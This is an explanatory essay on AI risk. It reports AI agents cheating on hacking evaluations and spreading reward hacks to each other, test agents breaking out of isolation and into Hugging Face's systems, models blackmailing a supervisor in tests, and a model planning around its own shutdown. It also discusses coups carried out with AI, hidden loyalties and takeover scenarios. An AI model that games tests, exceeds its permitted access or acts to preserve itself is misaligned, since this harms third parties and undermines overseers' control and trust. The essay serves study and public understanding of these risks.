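The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, looked for cheating in its own tests of hacking ability, which allow models to break into some systems but not others. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model sometimes tried to cheat. More capable models did not cheat noticeably more or less often, which suggests that how developers train a model matters a great deal. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. One model, whose task a configuration error had made impossible, ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, but did no damage.

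Telling a model not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. The cheating rate fell from 33.0 per cent with no warning to 8.5 per cent with the strictest warning, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating under that warning, and four models cheated more when given a warning.

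### Agents that copy each other

A model that behaves well alone may behave badly in a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that any correct program would fail. Agents had instructions not to cheat, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

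When Vaid had agents work alone, only 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then let agents see a record of their teammates' work. If the record included a cheat that the automatic check had accepted, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents that then saw them still cheated.

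Vaid put one agent that always cheated into networks of 256 agents. The share of cheats rose from 11 per cent in the next round to 30 per cent three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12 per cent. Warnings were much less effective if the system had already accepted the cheat.

How often agents copied cheats depended heavily on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they show more about how cheating spreads than how often it starts. Warehouse robots that learned from a shared log of completed jobs could pass on shortcuts in a similar way, but Vaid's agents wrote programs and did not operate robots.

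### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents trying to cheat on a test broke into OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models, with weaker safeguards than its customers' versions have. The agents were meant to work separately and offline, but before the break-ins they found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet.

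According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of the main causes of the incident was that agents searched for answers online. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident were among those 198. Most agents already had the answer they needed but carried on because they wrongly believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it.

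The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board in one week and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents worked hard to fool the automatic scorer, but they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

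Some agents strayed from their own tasks and began gathering passwords and access that might help the group, much as instrumental convergence would predict. Others refused to take part, and one called the hacking "clearly unethical". OpenAI, which calls the incident a "warning shot", later found that the normal ChatGPT software and instructions can make such break-ins more than 100 times less likely.

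### Why cheating worries people

Cheating is a clear case of misalignment, because the agent pursues a passing score when the user wants the work done. But it isn't an attempt to seize power. People who cheat on their expenses rarely go on to try that, and an agent that deletes another team's file to complete its task has no evident plan for the world afterwards.

Gray Swan nevertheless files cheating under "Loss of control". Cheating is a concern partly because the same tendency can do more harm in a more capable system. A weak agent that can't solve a problem may copy an answer from a website, while the agents in July broke into another company. AISI adds that better models may find ways to cheat that are harder to detect, so the danger could grow even if the rate of cheating stayed the same.

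According to InternetUA, Anthropic found in August 2026 that models that learned to cheat in training later developed more serious kinds of misalignment. If this happens generally, a developer who accidentally rewards cheating could end up with a model that is untrustworthy even in situations where nobody rewarded it. However, one of the most capable public models has the lowest rate of cheating in Gray Swan's test, so more capable models don't necessarily cheat more.

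### Are the tests too artificial?

Critics point out that the blackmail test is contrived. A person who opened an inbox and found both a threat to their job and the means of blackmailing their boss would suspect a set-up. But even rare situations occur if agents do enough work. If agents handled a billion tasks a year and one in a million presented a similar situation, they would encounter a thousand such cases a year.

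Evidence from ordinary use is patchier. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. The most common problem is overeagerness. About 79 per cent of the incidents caused minor harm or none, while 121 were severe. Nobody has verified the reports, a language model sorted them, and people seldom post about an agent that did its job. The complaints suggest that agents do misbehave outside the laboratory, but mostly in mundane ways.

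Another objection is that the models are role-playing. They have learned from many stories about machines that turn on their makers, so they may continue a story about a threatened machine in the usual way. Anthropic's success with stories about admirable AI systems gives this explanation some support. It is only partly reassuring, because a robot playing a rebellious machine could do as much damage as one that was really rebelling. But it would matter for a forecast, because a habit picked up from fiction should be easier to train away than a strategy that helps the model reach its goals.

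The wording of a prompt can also encourage the behavior being tested. Vaid found that lone agents cheated in 30 of 68 trials when they started with an empty record and were told that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Agents in teams cheated in only 4 of 68 trials when they also had an empty record but were not told this. DeepMind's shutdown results likewise indicate that unclear instructions caused much of the resistance. Thorstad adds that the shutdown test involved no significant harm and that the remaining problem was largely confined to one of thirteen models. These are good reasons not to treat the highest figures as typical. But clear instructions did not stop all the cheating in Kouremetis's tests, and people will give household robots much vaguer orders than researchers give AI systems in tests.

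Test recognition is the most difficult problem, because it makes both good and bad results hard to trust. A model that recognises a test might misbehave because nobody will get hurt, or behave well because someone is watching. In Anthropic's 2025 study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the supervisor 55 per cent of the time when it wrote that the situation was real, but less than 7 per cent when it wrote that it was in a test. In a discussion of *From 8B to Frontier*, a small 2026 repeat of the blackmail tests, one participant describes the latest Claude and GPT models as "incredibly smart" at telling tests from real use.

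Even a test that no model could recognise would leave some doubt, because a model that behaved perfectly in 1,000 trials might still misbehave about three times in every 1,000. The July break-in avoids part of the problem because the agents knew they were in a test but also knew that Hugging Face was outside it. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but continued.

### Disobedience or domination?

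These results count heavily against the idea that AI systems reliably do as they are told. Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun expected superintelligent robots to "remain under our command", but much weaker systems have already broken explicit rules, misled their users and attacked a company that had nothing to do with their task. The differences between models show that developers can make such behavior rarer, but no developer has eliminated it yet.

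There is much less evidence against "will not seek domination." No model in these experiments tried to gain lasting control over people in general. The models that used blackmail were trying to influence one supervisor, and most of the agents in the July attack were trying to pass a test. Joe Carlsmith's estimate concerned misaligned agents whose power-seeking does roughly a trillion dollars of damage, and nothing so far has come close to that.

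The fact that AI models haven't tried to take control of the world is also weak evidence that they never would. Today's systems are unlikely to succeed, so even an agent that would benefit from taking control has no good reason to try. More informative evidence would come from agents that seek access they don't need for any task, or that resist a clear order to stop in real use.

凤凰网's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026) describes a case disclosed by OpenAI, in which an internal model working as a research assistant read in a staff chat that a system update would shut it down. The model considered having an outside process restart it, but dropped the idea. It then saved handover notes, warned the researchers about the interruption and asked them for a missing access key, which it used to move itself to the new system. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, doesn't regard this as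 misalignment, but warns that a model that thinks about shutdown and prepares for it could make other kinds of misalignment more serious.

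## What protection is lost when human labour is no longer needed?

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face depended on people throughout. People had built their computers, supplied their electricity and could turn it off. According to Alexander, OpenAI has also built a system called Control Room, which can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order.

Human rulers depend on people too. The philosopher David Hume pointed out in 1741 that even a sultan who drove his subjects like animals had to win over his own guards. Nobody has ever run a society without the cooperation of many people, and this has limited how much harm a tyrant can do. General-purpose robots could remove that limit by doing the work of guards, miners and electricians.

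The robots in Čapek's play discover too late that they depend on humans. By the time they win, they have killed everyone who knew how to make robots, and Helena has burned the instructions. The robots are wearing out, and they beg the last builder to rediscover how to make them.

### Who would keep the machines running?

*Robots will not achieve world domination* (Electronic Design, 2014) summarises five reasons why machines won't rule the world, which the journalist Timothy B. Lee gave in Vox that year. One is that machines rely on people for energy, raw materials and repair. Lee conceded that engineers might develop robots to look after other machines, but he saw a problem of "infinite regress". Robots able to build, fix and supply all the world's machines would be so complex that they would need still more robots to service them. Living things avoid this problem because they consist of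 relatively simple cells that copy themselves, and robots have nothing similar.

The regress is infinite only if every robot needs a different and more complicated robot to repair it. Two robots of the same model could repair each other, just as surgeons operate on surgeons. Factories already use lathes to make parts for lathes. Together, the robots would need to be able to make and repair everything they depend on, including mines, power stations and chip factories.

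Lee's comparison with the cell is still useful as a point about size. A bacterium can copy itself from a few simple chemicals, but the smallest industrial system that could do so might be as large as a national economy. Advanced computer chips are probably the hardest part of such a system to reproduce. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on these chips, and each machine has more than 100,000 parts from suppliers around the world.

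In 2026, Lee was still arguing about this, debating the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Cotra proposes self-sufficient AI as a milestone, meaning AI systems with enough factories, mines and robots to maintain themselves and increase their numbers if every human died of plague one day. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) considers this plausible within five to ten years. PulseAugur's *AI experts clash on timeline for self-sufficient AI* reports that Lee thinks it could take 50 years or longer, because robots and driverless cars have progressed more slowly than people expected.

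### Robots that build robots

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, describe how robots might come to build more robots without human workers. They expect three stages. First, AI directs human workers, telling each one what to do next, which makes them much more productive. Robots then replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. In the last stage, machines build things almost atom by atom. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robots and their factories could at first double in number about once a year.

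Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure from American government data on what 402 industries buy from each other. Binder calculates that if an economy could manufacture its own workers and put all of its output into expansion, its physical output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. Today's economy can't grow this fast because new factories would have nobody to staff them.

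Suppose there are 100,000 robots that can build robots. Reaching a billion means multiplying their number by 10,000, and since

2¹³ = 8,192,

this takes a little over 13 doublings. The table shows how much depends on the speed.

| Time for each doubling | Robots after ten years | Years to reach a billion |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 102 million | 13 |
| Two years | 3.2 million | 27 |

Companies have probably shipped close to 100,000 humanoids already, but none of these robots can run a gear factory, so the 13 years in Binder's calculation haven't started. The calculation assumes AI that can do any work a person can, and Binder says current systems are not close to this.

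People could shorten the wait by building the first robots themselves. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) suppose that robots suddenly become useful enough for demand to surge at the end of 2027. They think people could then make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. If people had built 10 million capable robots before the machines took over production, the number of robots would have to double fewer than seven times to reach a billion.

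### What would a billion robots need?

Gears are the tightest limit on humanoids at present. A motor spins fast but weakly, so most joints need a precise set of gears, called a reducer, to turn that speed into strength. Denain and Rivière estimate that a fairly simple humanoid needs six reducers of one common type, and that the world makes about 3 million of these a year. If humanoid makers bought them all, they could build

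3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000

humanoids a year. At that rate a billion would take 2,000 years. Suppliers can expand, though, because reducers don't require the extreme precision or clean rooms that computer chips do. Denain and Rivière think a sudden rise in demand could increase output 10 to 30 times by 2030.

New factories also take at least six to nine months to build in China, and usually two years or more elsewhere. To make 10 million humanoids a year, companies would need about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas.

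Electricity would be another constraint. A billion robots using an average of 500 watts each would need 500 gigawatts, about a seventh of the electricity the world now generates, not counting the data centres that run their AI models. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double at first and then two years to double again. He finds that cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, and that an economy that gave up fossil fuels would double about every two years. Other minerals would not run short for a long time.

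These limits would slow the robots down without stopping them. They would also make it very hard for machines to become independent in secret, since nobody can hide 20 giant factories and the power stations that supply them. People would have years to intervene. Whether they did would depend on the owners, who would be getting very rich, and on rival countries, each afraid of falling behind.

Machines would need fewer than a billion robots to do without people, but even a much smaller fleet would have to run every step of production, from mining to making microchips. That looks unlikely within ten years, because today's robots struggle with buttons and stairs. Cotra's timeline of five to ten years would require robot hands and robot production to improve much faster than they have so far.

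The last few human jobs would matter more for control than for growth. Binder notes that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because people could move from the other tasks. But the people doing those remaining tasks could stop production by refusing to work.

### Would people help a machine?

Lee also argued that power depends more on relationships than on intelligence. He reasoned that any plausible plan to take over the world would require the cooperation of thousands of people, and that a computer would be no better at recruiting them than a human scientist.

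A little arithmetic supports him. If 1,000 people know about a plot and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about one in 23,000. But that assumes the helpers know what they are helping with. An AI could divide the plan into ordinary jobs, such as renting a warehouse or delivering a parcel, and pay a different person for each. When researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, the model told a worker on the TaskRabbit website that it had a vision impairment, and he solved a captcha for it (a puzzle meant to keep out software). The researchers had prompted and assisted the model, so the test shows only that the worker didn't need to know whom he was helping.

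Other AI agents could replace many of the human accomplices. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and nobody had to win their trust in person first.

A machine could also need people's work without needing their consent. French railway workers kept trains running under the German occupation in the Second World War, though some sabotaged them. A machine that controlled enough money or weapons might likewise keep electricians at work against their will. So the argument from dependence is good evidence that a machine would have reason to keep people alive, but much weaker evidence that it would leave them free.

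### Could software cause a catastrophe without robots?

RAND, an American research organisation, examined in 2025 whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, a disease or deliberate heating of the planet. The Sociable lists four things that an AI would need in all three cases:

- the objective of causing extinction
- the ability to act through important physical systems, such as power grids or laboratories
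- the ability to survive without people to maintain it
- the ability to persuade or deceive people so that they help and don't notice

The third condition repeats Lee's argument that an AI that killed its maintainers would soon stop working. Even a deadly pandemic would miss isolated communities, so the AI would have to find and kill the survivors. Michael Vermeer, one of the RAND researchers, concludes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that extinction "wouldn't be that easy".

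Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI which had already taken control could take as long as it liked to kill the survivors. This is a fair answer about extinction, but it assumes that the takeover has already succeeded.

A catastrophe doesn't require extinction, and two of RAND's four conditions for extinction aren't necessary for mass death. Somebody could release a disease without wanting everyone to die, and an AI that helped would not need to outlive its maintainers. The most dangerous combination in the near term may be a person who wants to kill and an AI model that supplies the expertise. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. An attacker would still need laboratory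 work done, but a few people could do it without robots.

Cyberattacks have so far caused disruption but not mass death. In December 2015, hackers cut the power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine. Technicians drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored the supply within about six hours. Malicious software called NotPetya did an estimated $10 billion of damage worldwide in 2017, but is not known to have caused large numbers of deaths. A longer, nationwide failure of electricity, water and hospitals could kill many thousands.

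The Ukrainian repair also shows a less obvious benefit of human labour, which is that crews can restore power when an attack disables automated systems. A power company that replaced its crews with robots would save money every year, but it would have no such backup if an attacker disabled the robots and the grid together. It could keep some crews and have them practise, though they would seem to have little to do.

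Biological and cyber catastrophes are near-term risks, because they could happen before robots become capable or common. If the prediction that the next ten years will bring only disruption covers AI as well as robots, these risks count directly against it. They are much less relevant to robots themselves.

### Soldiers who can refuse

On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Many of them moved slowly, and enough lawmakers got inside to vote against it. Yoon lifted martial law about six hours after declaring it. The Constitutional Court later gave part of the credit to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

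Robots would not have hesitated unless someone had designed them to. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that a small group could use AI to seize power, or an elected leader could use it to stay in office illegally, because AI can replace the people whose cooperation a coup now requires. They describe three ways this could happen.

Most simply, a leader could openly make AI systems loyal to himself. A president might insist that military robots obey him directly, and call this ordinary civilian control. Someone who helps to build a system could also secretly train it to serve them at a chosen moment. If an army bought all its robots from one supplier, every one of them could have the same hidden loyalty. Finally, one company or agency might have sole access to an AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

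Seizing a country takes far fewer robots than running its economy. European countries have roughly one police officer for every 300 people, so a country of 50 million would need about

50,000,000 ÷ 300 ≈ 170,000

robots to replace its police. Even the current supply of gears would be enough for that many humanoids in a few months, if no other maker wanted them. The robots don't have to look like people, either. Denain and Rivière estimate that companies made about 81,000 four-legged robots in 2025, and inspection, security and surveillance were driving the growth. The cheapest cost about $1,600.

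Surveillance also takes less labour than it did. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 for a population of 16 million, and a larger number of informers. A small fraction of that staff could now use software to read a whole country's messages, and the human police who remained loyal could make the arrests.

A dictator who replaced his human guards with robots would still have to trust the people who maintained the robots and the AI that controlled them. One commenter on the coup report argues that using AI to carry out a human coup would also make a takeover by AI much easier, because the plotters would have nobody else to check what their machines were doing.

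Robots could let a leader stage a coup with fewer willing soldiers. If a coup now takes 50,000 soldiers and machines reduce that to 5,000, many more leaders could find enough. That could happen within ten years, probably first in countries where the courts and parliament are already weak. An entirely robotic coup is unlikely in the next few years, because today's robots would have trouble making an arrest, and most armies and police forces will still consist mainly of people in the early 2030s.

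### Can a robot refuse an illegal order?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to build AI systems that refuse to help with coups, and to let outsiders inspect them for secret loyalties. They also recommend strong security against tampering and want several independent parties to have access to the most powerful systems. They propose that military AI systems should obey the law, not only the commander, and that no single person should control all of them.

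These are good proposals, but they depend on who can change the software. A president who appoints the people in charge of updates can have a rule removed. An army could require approval from a court and from the opposition before changing how its robots respond to orders, though generals would object that this is too slow in a war. It could also buy robots from several companies, so that no single engineer could corrupt them all.

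The law is often unclear just when it matters, as in a disputed election where each side claims to be the lawful government. A robot that decided between them would have more political power than it should have.

Letting robots refuse orders is also in some tension with the advice that they should never resist being switched off, since a robot that can refuse may seem like one that people don't fully control. The two requirements are compatible if refusing only means not acting. A police robot that won't fire on a crowd can still let anyone with authority turn it off, and it can't fire while it is off. But a robot that can only refuse to act couldn't protect the crowd from other robots, which a loyal human soldier might do.

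The safest option for now is to keep enough human soldiers and police that a leader depends on them. A democracy could set a legal minimum, but it would have to pay their wages, and soldiers would die whom robots could have replaced. It would also have to worry about a rival. Binder points out that when industrial output doubles each year, a two-year head start means four times the production, and that a small country with automated factories could outgun a much more populous one without them. Davidson and MacAskill discuss why authoritarian governments might have an advantage in such a race in *When will AI transform the physical world?*

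### How people could lose control without a coup

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a catastrophe in which people slowly lose influence as institutions come to depend less on human labour and consent. It involves no plot, army or power-seeking machine. People influence society openly by voting and choosing what to buy, and less visibly because companies and governments can't function without their work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would weaken both kinds of influence, first in one part of society and then in others.

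The loss of protection begins in the economy, where companies replace workers with AI and robots to save money, and people's share of income falls. Managers then also hand over decisions, since firms that wait for a person to approve each one lose business to firms that don't. As people have less to spend, companies have less reason to make what people want and more reason to supply other companies' machines.

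AI systems also change culture as they write more of the news, songs and arguments that people encounter and become companions to many of them. In the past, an idea that led its believers to starve tended to disappear with them. Ideas that harm people could persist in a society that no longer needs their work, and AI could make those ideas very persuasive.

Governments need citizens to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices, which gives them a reason to keep citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. If machines generate the revenue and do the work of soldiers and clerks, that reason weakens. AI systems might also draft and carry out laws, until elected politicians no longer understand what they are approving.

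Each change makes the others harder to reverse. People with less money have less influence on politics, a government that depends on automated companies writes laws to suit them, and the media tell everyone this is progress. *Why do we need social singularity?* notes that Kulveit and colleagues compare people in the most extreme version of this scenario to cattle on an industrial farm.

David Duvenaud, who also co-wrote the paper, summarised the central argument for 80,000 Hours: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He thinks Western citizens have had freedom and property rights for the past two or three centuries because granting them was the best way to get growth. He fears that people living on a government income would become something like full-time activists, because lobbying would be their only way to get ahead.

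History only partly supports this argument. Slave owners needed slaves and landlords needed serfs, yet the lives of slaves and serfs could be very bad. Labour protects people when they can withdraw it, which usually requires some legal freedom and the ability to organise. Being needed gives workers something to bargain with, and without it they must rely on other people's goodwill or on rights that somebody else enforces.

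### States that live on oil

Kulveit and colleagues compare an automated society to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing its people. Binder similarly warns that full automation "could make every state a petrostate."

The political scientist Michael Ross tested the idea in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He found that countries more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after allowing for income and other differences. He suggested that oil money lets governments keep taxes low, buy support and pay for security forces.

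Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed countries over much longer periods, in some cases starting before the discovery of oil, and found that growing dependence on oil or minerals did not generally make a country more authoritarian. Many oil states were autocracies to begin with. Norway, already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, remained one and put much of the money into a fund for its citizens.

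Norway's experience is encouraging for countries that are democratic before robots arrive. But Norway still taxes its people and needs their work, so it has never faced the situation that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Neither has any other oil state, because even an absolute monarch who lives on oil needs soldiers, doctors and cleaners.

The Gulf monarchies suggest that people can lose political influence without becoming poor. Qatar's citizens pay no income tax and receive generous public services, but have little political say. Foreigners do most of the work there and have fewer rights than citizens, which is further evidence that being needed isn't enough to secure equal rights. If robots replaced these workers, citizens might notice little change, but the workers would lose the only reason they are allowed to stay.

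### Ownership, votes and resistance

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages but doubts that this would make them lose control of the economy. Unless the law changes, people will own the robots and receive all the income, which AI systems could invest for them. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could take more than half in tax and give it to people. Because people would still have the money, they would also decide which songs and companions to pay for.

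Davidson argues convincingly that some people would keep control, but his reply offers little comfort to anyone who owns nothing. He agrees that these changes point strongly towards a concentration of wealth and power among a few people. He considers that outcome, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, about ten times as likely as an outcome in which aligned AI leaves every human powerless. Permanent rule by a few hundred owners could still be a catastrophe for everyone else.

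Davidson also questions how the heads of a few governments and AI companies could drift into losing power when they would have truthful AI advisers to warn them. He argues that because there are so few of these leaders, they could agree to limit their competition.

A country that spent more on its people would have less to reinvest and would grow more slowly, and Binder's figures give a rough idea of the difference. An economy that reinvested everything would double about once a year, while one that spent half its output on its people would double every 20 months. If two such economies began at the same size, after ten years the first would have doubled ten times, to 1,024 times its original size, and the second six times, to 64 times. The second country's share of their combined output would have fallen from half to about 6 per cent. Its people would be far richer than before, but their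 rival's economy would be 16 times as large as theirs. They might accept this if they trusted the rival, but if they didn't, they would have a strong reason to cut spending on themselves.

Voters are another check. In a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one reader wonders what would stop a politician from winning with a slogan such as "everyone is starving while we build gold statues". In a working democracy, probably nothing would stop them. Another participant replies that AI systems may follow people's wishes faithfully and still let them drift into trouble, because many people don't want to disrupt things or hear bad news. Davidson describes a similar danger, in which companies sell AI that flatters its users and plays down distant risks because customers like that.

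The economist Tyler Cowen is less worried. In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), he asks when humans were ever in control. He writes that a single person already has almost no bargaining power if society unites against him, but that societies hardly ever do this. He sees no reason to expect AI systems in China and America to collude against people either, and predicts "checks and balances forever."

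Gradual disempowerment doesn't require worldwide collusion, which Cowen is probably right to consider unlikely. American horses lost their work to cars without car makers colluding. A lone individual is safer now than he looks because other people need workers, customers and voters like him, and a society that mistreated such people at random would harm itself. That protection would be weaker if nobody needed such people.

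*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that Kulveit and colleagues leave out conflict. People threatened by new machines have often fought back. The Luddites smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Resistance would also vary between countries. The European Union, with its stronger protection for workers, might absorb the shock better than the United States, and China's government might control the technology more tightly. These differences would make a worldwide and permanent loss of control less likely. But according to the essay, people whose living depended on AI companies could also form a powerful bloc to defend those companies.

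Gradual disempowerment could begin soon, but it is unlikely to become irreversible by 2036. Even in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, workers still receive about 45 per cent of national income in 2030, so governments would still have to care what they think. Davidson points out that a slow process also gives people time to notice it and respond.

But waiting is risky, because some of the best means of resistance work only while people are needed. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days and won limits on how studios could use AI. The studios agreed partly because they were running out of scripts. A union whose members a studio could replace with software would have to win the same limits in court or in parliament, so workers who want such rules have good reason to demand them early.

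## Why do forecasters disagree about moderate and catastrophic outcomes?

The time workers have to win such rules depends on how fast AI improves and how fast employers and governments adopt it. Forecasts range from decades of gradual change to a possible takeover by machines within a year. Forecasters can see much the same evidence, so a lot of their disagreement is about how to interpret it.

### The case for slow change

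*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best general case for expecting moderate outcomes in the near term. They compare AI to electricity, which transformed the economy over decades while people stayed in control. They also separate invention, application and adoption, which happen at different speeds. In an example from Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, building a better language model is invention, using it to power a legal research tool is application, and getting law firms to use the tool widely is adoption. AI companies control the speed of invention but not of adoption, which is up to the law firms.

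Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, divide adoption into early use and a later stage of adaptation. With electricity, adaptation was the slow stage. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came about forty years after the first power stations, when owners had rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor. A warehouse that buys a few humanoid robots to carry crates is still at the early-use stage.

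Slow adoption leaves time to correct mistakes. Suppose 1,000 robots share a dangerous fault, and engineers take six months to notice and fix it. By then, about 1,400 robots will have the fault if the number of robots doubles every year, and 64,000 will if it doubles every month. But slow adoption only helps with faults that show up early. A robot army with a hidden loyalty to its maker might cause no accidents until its maker used it.

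Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what an AI system can do from how much power people give it. They expect companies to keep AI under control because a poorly controlled system makes too many expensive mistakes, and they want regulation where that incentive is too weak. The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence against this expectation, since OpenAI had a strong incentive to keep its agents offline and failed to do so.

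Since 2025, the two authors have mostly clarified their thesis rather than changed it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* stresses that "normal" doesn't mean predictable. They write that AI companions and "AI psychosis" surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections has not materialised. They made their most important concession in a 2025 Asterisk article written with some of their main opponents, agreeing that AI able to do nearly everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived and came into use soon. The moderate forecast therefore depends on such AI not arriving soon, as well as on slow adoption.

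### AI 2027 and its changing dates

Those opponents, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, an American company automates coding in 2027 and then AI research. Each generation of AI helps build a better one, and by the end of the year AI far surpasses people.

The story then has two endings. In one, the company slows down and keeps control. In the other, it races against China and fails to notice that its AI is deceiving it. The AI directs the construction of huge numbers of robots, and once it has enough robots to do without people, it releases a biological weapon. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reports that in this ending the AI kills everyone by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres.

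The authors have since moved their dates in both directions:

| When | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Around the end of 2025 | AI codes autonomously in the early 2030s and reaches superintelligence in 2034 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors of the update expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

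AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines automated coding as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. A superhuman AI researcher is a later milestone, reached when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The August and November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

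*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) attributes the large November change mainly to a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI has sped up progress 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied a less than 4 per cent chance of such a large effect by November.

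Outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate also covers only one company, and METR would not be surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

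The AI 2027 scenario has been fairly accurate so far. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent of the prediction, though China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario expected. The forecasters graded their own work, but they published the misses too.

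Kokotajlo also has a good earlier record. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* credits him with a 2021 blog post that got most of the next five years right, although he expected AI to beat people at the game Diplomacy in 2025 and it did so in 2022. (The blog's author helped to write *AI 2027*.) That record is a reason to take his forecasts of AI ability seriously, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a very capable AI would kill anyone, which no past forecast has tested.

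### Two readings of the same facts

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. Over a year that comes to

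2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10,

or a tenfold increase. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continued for another year, they would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

Even people who follow these measurements closely have found them hard to predict. In January, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours. By March, a new model had already reached about 12 hours, so Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her guess was much too low. The November figure of 27 hours is close to that guess, but METR had changed the tasks, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

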